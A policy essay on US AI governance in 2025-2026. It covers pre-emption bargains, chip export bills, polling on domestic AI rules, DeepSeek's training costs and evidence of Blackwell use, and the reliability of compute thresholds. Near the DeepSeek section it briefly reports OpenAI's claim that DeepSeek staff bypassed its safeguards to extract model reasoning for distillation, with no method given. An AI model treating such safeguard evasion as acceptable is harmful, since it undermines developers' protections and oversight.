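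In the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan openly offered federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year pre-emption of state laws that specifically regulated model development. State laws on how people use AI would have remained in force. Some safety groups rejected the offer. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the pre-emption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that it did not justify overriding the states.

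The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its pre-emption of state laws, strengthened its audits, and won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI called it the strongest safety proposal so far, according to Capitol Releases, though AVERI promotes independent auditing of AI and had an obvious reason to favor the bill. Still, the change shows that safety groups had bargaining power, which they lacked when Biden's order was the only federal rule. Developers want relief from state laws, and safety groups can help or hinder that. Anthropic's draft offered a similar exchange, and after safety advocates complained, the company said it would rewrite the passage on state laws.

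None of these bargains involved supporting chip controls in return for support for domestic reporting. Safety groups already support export controls, so hawks have not had to accept oversight at home to get their help on exports.

### The defence bill of December 2026

Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put three export measures in the next defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the anti-smuggling Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking machines. Cooper and Burke (2026) wrote in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee.

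Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies asked the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should protect American technology without harming the chip industry. The same coalition had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

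Then Nvidia lost much of its influence. Jensen Huang resigned in November after reports about his personal life raised security concerns, and returned less than two weeks later. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) credits the affair with reviving the chip bills. Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him on television two days later. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks questioned Huang's stated support for the GAIN AI Act, saying that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

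Shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, approved adding all three measures to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that he had never signalled support for them. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders expected to publish the final text within days. The text would also cover Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, a provision backed by Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

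Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign this one because he wants its military spending. Steinhauser was less sure, putting the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. None of the three measures would require American developers to report training runs.

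Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then expire, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Risk Evaluation Act will have to reintroduce them. Warren is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, and Cantwell, who opposed the Diffusion Rule, is in line to replace Cruz at the Commerce Committee. Solender reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately urged his party's leaders to set up a bipartisan House committee on AI.

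The new majority can bring bills to a vote that Johnson would not. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A compute-reporting law that Trump opposed would therefore need votes from Hawley, Banks and many Republicans who have so far voted only on chips.

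## Opinion surveys and the 2026 elections

In polls, large majorities of voters in both parties favour restrictions on both chip sales and American developers. Few voters seem to share the view, common among Republican politicians, that the government should restrict chip sales but not American developers.

Many of the most detailed polls come from groups that have a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) argues for caution about AI, as TIME notes, and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for domestic safeguards. Gallup and the Associated Press have less of a stake, but they ask vaguer questions.

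### Selling chips and renting them out

In May 2026 YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China. Respondents read one argument for selling the chips and one for keeping the biggest possible lead, then chose between "We should sell AI chips to China" and "We should prohibit the sale of AI chips to China". A second question offered everyone the compromise of selling only chips a year or two behind the best. 58 per cent still wanted to ban all sales, 33 per cent would sell only the older chips, which is close to Trump's H200 policy, and 9 per cent would sell the best ones.

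The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,023 likely voters about the three chip bills on 18 June 2026. The questions in *Export Control Toplines* (2026) described each bill in a sentence and gave no argument against it, which probably raised support. *AIPI Survey*, an older poll of 1,053 people dated 3 May with no year, asked "Should we restrict Chinese companies’ access to cloud compute?" and gave both sides, including the objection that a restriction would speed up Chinese chipmaking.

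| Proposal | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all AI chip sales to China | 58% | 50% | 55% | 67% |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 66% | 63% | 61% | 72% |
| MATCH Act | 63% | 59% | 50% | 77% |
| Chip Security Act | 60% | 57% | 54% | 68% |
| Restrict Chinese firms' use of American cloud computing | 61% | 49% | 57% | 76% |

Support for every proposal was highest among Republicans, but at least half of Democrats backed each one except the cloud restriction. Only 10 per cent of respondents opposed that restriction outright.

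American Compass also asked people who opposed at least some chip sales for their best reason. Among those who would ban all sales, 44 per cent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party, while 17 per cent chose the argument about building the biggest lead. Many voters who sound like China hawks on chips therefore seem to worry about the technology as well as the rivalry, which could make them more open to domestic rules.

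### Rules for American developers

Three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep its safety and data-security rules for AI even if that slowed progress, or put speed first and accept fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry with China. The fieldwork ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026).

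Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so someone thinking of data privacy and someone thinking of biological weapons could have given the same answer.

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, just after Trump had asked developers to submit models for voluntary testing. It asked whether the government should set up a "formal review process" for leading models before any wide release. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that 68 per cent supported the idea, including 76 per cent of Democrats, 63 per cent of independents and 64 per cent of Republicans. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the same institute, reports that voters also preferred a required review to a voluntary one by 65 per cent to 22.

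Americans for Responsible Innovation surveyed about 750 Republican voters in May. Of these, 71 per cent wanted mandatory testing, 17 per cent preferred voluntary testing and 12 per cent wanted none, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). A less fair question in the same survey offered a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's, government approval before release, or "Neither" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The first two options drew a combined 91 per cent, but a Republican who wanted voluntary testing, or only a confidential report to BIS, had to choose "Neither".

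General unease about AI probably explains part of this support. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. It also reports a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

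### Asking the same people about both

To find out whether people who want to restrict China also want domestic rules, a poll has to ask the same people about both. AIPI surveyed 1,228 people on both subjects between 19 and 21 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI while the poll was under way.

In *AIPI Toplines* (2025), the AI Policy Institute asked whether Congress should outlaw exports of powerful AI models to China and other possible adversaries. Sixty-six per cent of Republicans, 62 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of independents said yes. The institute also asked respondents to choose between no regulation of AI systems themselves and "safety mandates", under which a government board would have to certify an advanced model before its developer could release it. Republicans chose the mandates by 74 per cent to 8, Democrats by 74 to 7 and independents by 70 to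 5.

AIPI did not publish how the two answers overlapped, but the totals set limits. The share of Republicans who wanted both the export ban and the mandates must have been at least

66% + 74% − 100% = 40%.

Only 8 per cent of respondents chose no regulation at all, so at most 8 per cent wanted both the export ban and no regulation at home. The true figure was probably lower.

That 8 per cent is an imperfect measure of the hawkish, anti-regulation camp. The export question was about models, not chips. More importantly, voters could choose only a licensing board or nothing, and some who chose the board might have preferred voluntary testing. Still, the mandates went much further than Biden's reporting duty, and three-quarters of Republicans accepted them in the week Trump abolished that duty.

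A third question in the same poll came closer to the choice that Vance and Kratsios describe. Respondents said whether the best way to keep a lead over China was to restrict China's progress or to help American companies with subsidies and less regulation. Republicans preferred restrictions by 45 per cent to 27, and the rest were unsure.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Majorities across party lines supported slowing China's AI development. Majorities also supported stricter rules at home, even if those rules made the United States somewhat less competitive. The article gives no percentages for either question.

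Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) tested the connection statistically in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Of these, 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten. Respondents also rated how worried they would be if China led the world in AI, and chose whom they would trust to "manage and operate" advanced systems.

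People who worried more about China were no more likely to say that no oversight was necessary. They were more likely to trust the US government, with a regression coefficient of 0.135. Each extra point of worry therefore multiplied the odds of choosing the government over "none of the above" by

e^0.135 = 1.14,

an increase of about 14 per cent. Worry about China also raised trust in private firms, by a slightly smaller amount. Running an AI system is different from regulating one, so the result doesn't show that hawks want compute reporting. It does count against the idea that fear of China turns ordinary people against oversight.

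### Safety or beating China

Politicians often present a choice between safety rules and the race with China. Cruz has argued that beating China must come before efforts to regulate AI safety, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. When pollsters offer voters that choice, most pick safety, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the wording.

Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters from December 2025 in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. That question mentioned no downside to being careful, but in May 2026 Politico's pollsters asked whether people wanted AI to be safe and well regulated even if China developed faster. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that 54 per cent of Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement chose safety. MAGA voters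 split evenly, with 42 per cent for safety and 42 per cent for beating China with fewer safeguards. Even so, only 13 per cent of all Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI.

Those MAGA voters are the best evidence that some of the public share the politicians' position. They are the Republicans most likely to follow Trump's lead, and a politician who supports chip export controls but opposes domestic rules has a constituency among them, though not a majority even in this group.

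*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Respondents rated the importance of human control and competition with China separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. A YouGov (2026) survey from 29 May to 1 June found that majorities across party lines thought AI was advancing too quickly: 71 per cent of Democrats, 59 per cent of independents and 66 per cent of Republicans.

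In a July 2024 AIPI poll, whether respondents put competition with China first depended on the alternative they were offered. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reports that, by a 15-point margin, they prioritized keeping Americans safe from AI over staying ahead of China. When the choice was between more secure models that would keep AI from China and less secure ones that might protect free speech, they preferred keeping AI from China by 43 points.

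These comparisons draw on answers to different questions. An experiment could isolate the effect of a warning about China by showing it to a random half of respondents before asking everyone the same question about domestic rules. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest relevant experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents compared hypothetical regulations whose features the researchers varied at random, and tended to prefer safety to innovation. An older experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, randomly asked Americans to rate either their own country's AI research or China's, but it didn't measure how a warning about China affects support for regulation. The available research therefore doesn't show how many votes a reporting bill would lose because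 of the argument that "China will win."

### Do voters want compute reporting?

The poll that came closest to asking this is the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,132 registered voters, taken when President Biden's executive order on AI was new. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's* reports that 71 per cent thought "testing and monitoring of large, powerful AI training runs" were important and should be stronger. Only 10 per cent thought such requirements restricted companies unduly. Overall, 69 per cent of voters supported the order as a whole, as did 64 per cent of Republicans.

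This is encouraging for supporters of reporting, but the question combined monitoring with testing. A voter could support testing a dangerous model and have no opinion about quarterly reports to BIS. AIPI's summary of the results also doesn't indicate that respondents were told about trade secrets, the Defense Production Act or the risk that the reports could give spies a list of targets.

Party loyalty may matter more than any of these details. Robertson reports that by July 2024 the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and 43 per cent of Republicans told AIPI they favoured repeal, 20 points more than among Democrats. Voters were much keener on federal vetting when Trump was about to introduce it. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* (Mitchell 2026) reports a May 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 people for the Institute for Family Studies. In that poll,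 82 per cent wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4 per cent were opposed. A reporting duty introduced by a Republican president would probably poll better among Republicans than Biden's did.

Opponents could still change people's minds. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults arguments for and against government tests of AI used in decisions such as hiring and health care. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against the rules convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Pollsters who describe a rule without its drawbacks are therefore likely to overstate the support it would have after opponents campaigned hard against it.

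In Gallup's survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48 per cent wanted the government to do it. That favours the FRONTIER Act's independent audits over a system in which companies send their results only to BIS. Neither finding supports a threshold of 10^26 operations over one based on revenue, and few voters probably have an opinion on that.

### The November 2026 elections

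Politicians can ignore a popular policy if it doesn't affect how people vote. Politico reported in May that rival political action committees were spending millions of dollars on midterm candidates, with one side backing faster AI innovation and the other regulation. After the election, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

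The safety groups' success is hard to interpret because Democrats won both chambers by wide margins. If a Democrat backed by a safety group beat a Republican opposed to AI rules, the Democrat might have won without the group's money, or because voters were angry about prices. Campaign groups also choose whom to support, and one that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its spending achieves little.

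Even where AI influenced votes, the reason may have been unrelated to dangerous models. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots as the main campaign themes. A vote against a candidate over a local data centre does not show what the voter thinks about compute reporting.

The polls don't show that voters would punish a politician who supports chip export controls for opposing domestic rules. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 per cent of respondents called it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But respondents give up nothing by saying so, and the question combines regulation with jobs. Ortutay and Sanders found that 67 per cent disapproved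 of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party was better on the issue, so unhappy Republicans have little reason to switch parties.

A Republican primary between two supporters of chip export controls who disagreed about domestic compute reporting would be a better test. Hawley, Banks and Cruz, the Senate's best-known hawks and critics, were not up for re-election in 2026 because they had all won six-year terms in 2024.

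## What each side concluded from DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 in December 2024 and another, R1, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 model did, and was about as good. According to *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published both results. But DeepSeek charged about $2 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, and people who disagreed about export controls and compute oversight all cited DeepSeek in support of their own positions.

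### The $5.6 million training run

V3 contains 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of the model consists of small specialised networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia designed for China after the first export controls. The full run took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to

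2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

Many people took this figure as the price of catching up with OpenAI, but it covers only the final run. DeepSeek acknowledged that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei valued the 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips that DeepSeek reportedly had at about $1 billion. He also disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the American models DeepSeek compared with V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3's final run was therefore several times cheaper than an American equivalent, but not hundreds of times.

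Turning V3 into R1 cost very little more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 512 H800s running for about 198 hours and then about 80 hours, plus 5,000 chip-hours spent preparing data:

512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 = about 147,000 chip-hours.

At $2 an hour this is the $294,000 reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real costs, so Epoch AI checked the figures for V3. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, which gives

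6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The chips needed to run at only about 23 per cent of their top speed to do this much work in the reported time. Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and was puzzled instead by how expensive the run had been. The run still used only about one-thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which Biden's order required a report.

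### Did the export controls fail?

Nine days after R1 appeared, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. This argument holds only if the chip shortage caused the innovations and Chinese laboratories can keep up without the chips that Washington withholds.

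Some evidence supports the first claim. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow connections to other chips, by having chips keep calculating while data was in transit and by keeping as much traffic as possible on the fastest connections. A laboratory with H100s had less need for these techniques. But V3's division into small networks and its method of shrinking the model's working memory save money on any chip, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to develop both even with all the H100s it wanted. Amodei said that every leading laboratory regularly finds improvements like these, and he didn't think DeepSeek had far fewer resources than its American rivals.

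The second claim looks weaker after 2026. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April of that year, and their weights contain signs that the company used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Selling these chips to China requires a licence, and the US government is not known to have granted one. Training starts by filling a model with random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value, and traces of these numbers survive in the finished weights. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue describes searching for the starting values and hardware that would reproduce these traces. The traces in two V4 models matched Blackwell chips, as did those in four models from three other Chinese companies. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

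This is strong evidence about which chips DeepSeek used to start training, and fairly good evidence that it used them for the rest. It doesn't show where the chips were. Someone may have smuggled them into China, or DeepSeek may have rented them abroad, which would often have been legal before the November 2026 rule.

DeepSeek is also trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a priority and that Huawei might begin deliveries in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei chips had post-trained the larger V4 model. Post-training teaches a finished base model to follow instructions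 and solve problems, and it usually needs far less computing power than the initial training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chips are good at running models but that training models on them is still difficult.

In January 2025, people who said the export controls had failed argued that Chinese laboratories could do without the best American chips. By late 2026, the evidence was that the laboratories wanted those chips and had managed to use some. People can still call that a failure of the controls, but hawks see it as a reason for better enforcement.

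### Did the controls come too late?

Amodei thought DeepSeek's success showed that the controls had loopholes and that Washington was closing them. This part of the argument has held up well. BIS stopped sales of the H800 only in October 2023, and Nvidia later confirmed that it had delivered DeepSeek's H800s before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

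Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips, but that a million would be hard to hide. Smugglers seem to have done better than he expected. Feith's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents was about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. Newer chips count as more than one H100 each, and the total is spread across many companies, but China as a whole was still closer to having millions of chips than Amodei had hoped.

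The House Select Committee on China also wanted tighter controls. Its *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) said that DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of which might have reached it in violation of the rules. By the estimate the committee relied on, half of the chips were H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China when R1 came out. The figure is therefore stronger evidence of loose rules than of violations by DeepSeek, and it fits the committee's recommendation to restrict the H20.

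Senator Josh Hawley went much further, introducing a bill on 29 January 2025 to ban trade in AI technology with China, joint research with Chinese companies and American investment in Chinese AI. His office presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). It had no cosponsors when he introduced it, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025). Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that it would hurt American technical leadership. DeepSeek is a poor example for Hawley's case because it had published V3's weights and a detailed account of its methods. American laboratories could learn from these, and a ban on Chinese AI imports might have made that harder.

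### Cheaper training and the demand for chips

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's efficiency did not reduce China's need for chips. When a new method halves the cost of a result, he said, laboratories spend the same amount and train better models. Laboratories with the most chips benefit too. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has enough chips to run 10^25 operations and an American one has enough for 10^26. If both adopt a method that makes each operation twice as productive, the American laboratory still has ten times as much effective computing power.

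DeepSeek did roughly what this argument predicts. The table estimates the training compute of later models, excluding post-training, at six operations per parameter per token, using figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Times smaller than 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 |
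| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10 |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 23 |

Training V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as training V3, although DeepSeek's methods had improved in the meantime. Five months later, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro's knowledge, reasoning and coding ability before post-training, with less than half the operations.

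That second comparison should worry safety advocates, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. Amodei's argument is about America's lead over China. He guessed that the cost of training a model with a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $140 million to train now would cost about $9 million in two years. Export controls can delay when a Chinese laboratory can afford it, but probably not by many years.

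### Freeing American companies from rules

On 27 January 2025, Trump described DeepSeek's release as a wake-up call for American industry. Two weeks later, in Paris, Vance argued for light regulation and firm chip controls. The administration believed that the United States had serious competition and could not risk slowing its own companies down.

DeepSeek cannot have been the reason for revoking Biden's order, since Republicans had promised to do that in July 2024. It could justify the decision afterwards only if the reporting duty had been slowing American laboratories, and there is little sign that it was. The duty had produced one questionnaire in January 2024, and o1, the model R1 was meant to match, came out eight months later. The strongest Chinese models have also gained ground since the duty ended. This gives no support to the idea that reporting held American companies back, though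 it doesn't show that deregulation failed, because other things changed over the same period.

A stronger version of the administration's argument is that if the American lead is only a few months, even short delays matter. A licensing system that held up each release for three months could use up most of that lead. This is a strong objection to the kind of licence Romney proposed in 2024, but a weak one to a form that a company files while it continues training.

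The administration applied its lesson from DeepSeek to chip sellers too. By December 2025 it had agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, a better training chip than the H800s used to train V3. Hawks had welcomed deregulation at home, but the same argument, that rules were hurting American companies' sales, also worked against export controls.

### A run too small to report

V3 also seems to count against compute thresholds, because a model that shook the stock market was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Biden's domestic rule would not have applied to a Chinese company using its own chips. Even if DeepSeek had rented the chips from an American cloud company, V3's training run would have been too small to trigger the cloud rule, and its 2,048 chips came to about 2 per cent of the order's cluster threshold.

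The models that DeepSeek was copying or competing with in 2024 were probably below the threshold of 10^26 operations too, so it was too high to give warning of them. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $140 million, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. This weakens the defence that the threshold was meant to catch the first model with a new ability, rather than the cheaper ones that follow, and so give officials months to prepare before a Chinese laboratory caught up.

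This is a good argument against the number, but not against thresholds in general. The November 2026 export rule sets a much lower one. An H800 calculates as fast as an H200, so DeepSeek's cluster would score

2,048 × 15,800 = about 32 million

on the rule's measure of total processing performance, nearly three times its limit of 12 million. If a data centre in Malaysia had provided those chips to DeepSeek, its supplier would have needed a licence. A domestic threshold that low would cover many more American companies, however, and most of them would be doing nothing of interest to national security. The House China committee proposed a different remedy for export law, asking BIS to define models partly by what they can do, such as helping to create weapons.

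### The gap in late 2026

In January 2025 Amodei judged that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek was about six months behind in how efficiently it used computing power. An American AI executive told the House China committee that the American lead was closer to three months. By April 2026 DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. These figures measure different things, and most come from companies with a stake in the answer, but none suggests a lead of a year or more.

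The gap has since narrowed on at least one benchmark, LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and practical tasks. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 15 per cent at the start of 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after the release of V4.1-Flash, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

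The three per cent gap may understate the difference between the models. When scores are this high, comparing the points each model lost is more useful. DeepSeek lost 18.9 and Anthropic lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was about 14 per cent larger. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. DeepSeek also acknowledged in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that it still trailed much larger models on scientific work that needs expert knowledge, and the best closed models on tasks involving images. Public rankings also leave out American laboratories' unreleased models. CAISI, which has tested DeepSeek's models for the US government, is a more neutral judge than the developer.

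A small gap doesn't settle whether the controls work. Hawks can say China would be ahead without them, and critics can say China has nearly caught up despite them. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips, and it apparently used Blackwells, so it wasn't fully cut off from advanced chips either.

### Tighter controls and lighter rules

DeepSeek made America's lead over China look short, which strengthened the case for both slowing China down and speeding American companies up. Someone who learns that the lead is only a few months may reasonably want both, and Vance's position in Paris was consistent in this respect.

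Supporting chip export controls while opposing domestic compute thresholds becomes inconsistent when the reasons for the two positions conflict. Export controls make sense only if computing power matters a great deal. If DeepSeek proved that it no longer does, domestic thresholds are pointless, but so is keeping H200 chips out of China. Supporters of export controls who cite DeepSeek's V3 model against thresholds have to explain why it doesn't also count against the controls.

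Someone can reasonably support export controls while opposing a compute threshold. Export controls limit a country's total computing power, which is used for experiments and serving customers as well as for training, while a threshold applies to a single model based on the size of its training run. Total computing power can decide which country leads even if the size of a training run is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. But this doesn't explain opposition to the other half of Biden's order, which called for a list of large clusters. A hawk who thinks total computing power will decide the contest has a good reason to want that list.

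A lead of three to six months leaves American developers little time for caution, so safety advocates who accept Amodei's reasoning now have more reason to support export controls and a weaker case for delays at home. They can still ask developers for reports, which wouldn't delay development.

The House China committee concluded that DeepSeek had also very probably used distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. DeepSeek says its success didn't depend on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American. If OpenAI is right, American companies indirectly paid for part of R1's training, and no limit on chips would have prevented it. Along with tighter export controls, the committee wanted a federal agency to write security standards for American frontier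 developers, to protect their models from distillation and theft, but it did not ask those companies to report their training runs.

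## How well compute thresholds pick out dangerous models

DeepSeek's V3 achieved a lot with few operations. Whether it was an exception depends on how closely training compute tracks what models can do. To study this, researchers need to know how much compute each model used, but many developers don't publish the figure.

### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first uses a model's design to count the operations in its training. When a language model processes a token in training, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The total is about six operations per active parameter per token, which is the figure used in the estimates for DeepSeek's models.

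The second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and their utilisation, which is usually between 30 and 50 per cent in large training runs. Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has the details, because that avoids guessing the utilisation.

That guess can change the answer a good deal. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer reports that its larger model took about 88,000 hours on B200 chips. At 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, the most they could have done is

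88,000 × 3,600 × 2.25 × 10^15 = 7.1 × 10^23 operations.

The developer put the actual figure at 4.6 × 10^23, which implies 65 per cent utilisation. At a more usual 40 per cent, the figure would be 2.9 × 10^23. Both are far below the European Union's threshold of 10^25, so the difference has no legal effect here, but it could decide whether the law applied to a model close to a threshold.

Outsiders have a harder time working out how much compute a model used. Epoch AI allows for a threefold error either way when a developer has published the main details, a tenfold error when it has to make assumptions, and about a thirtyfold error when it is mostly guessing. If a developer has said almost nothing, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25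 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, according to Epoch AI's list of large models. A regulator who relied on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

Developers can count their own operations much more accurately than outsiders can, but regulators have to trust developers' counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and found that none had an independent technical way to check reported compute or discover undisclosed training runs.

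### How many models are above the thresholds

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that might have been. GPT-4 was one of the 33, at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

The first model known to have passed 10^26 was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It came out in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. No model known to have been large enough to report was therefore released while the order was in force. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need

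4.6 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 11.5 million seconds, or about 133 days,

to perform. Even with twice as many chips, xAI must have started the run before the revocation. Under the rule BIS had proposed, officials would have known about it months before the public did.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 training FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and that more than 200 would by 2030. It warned that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold.

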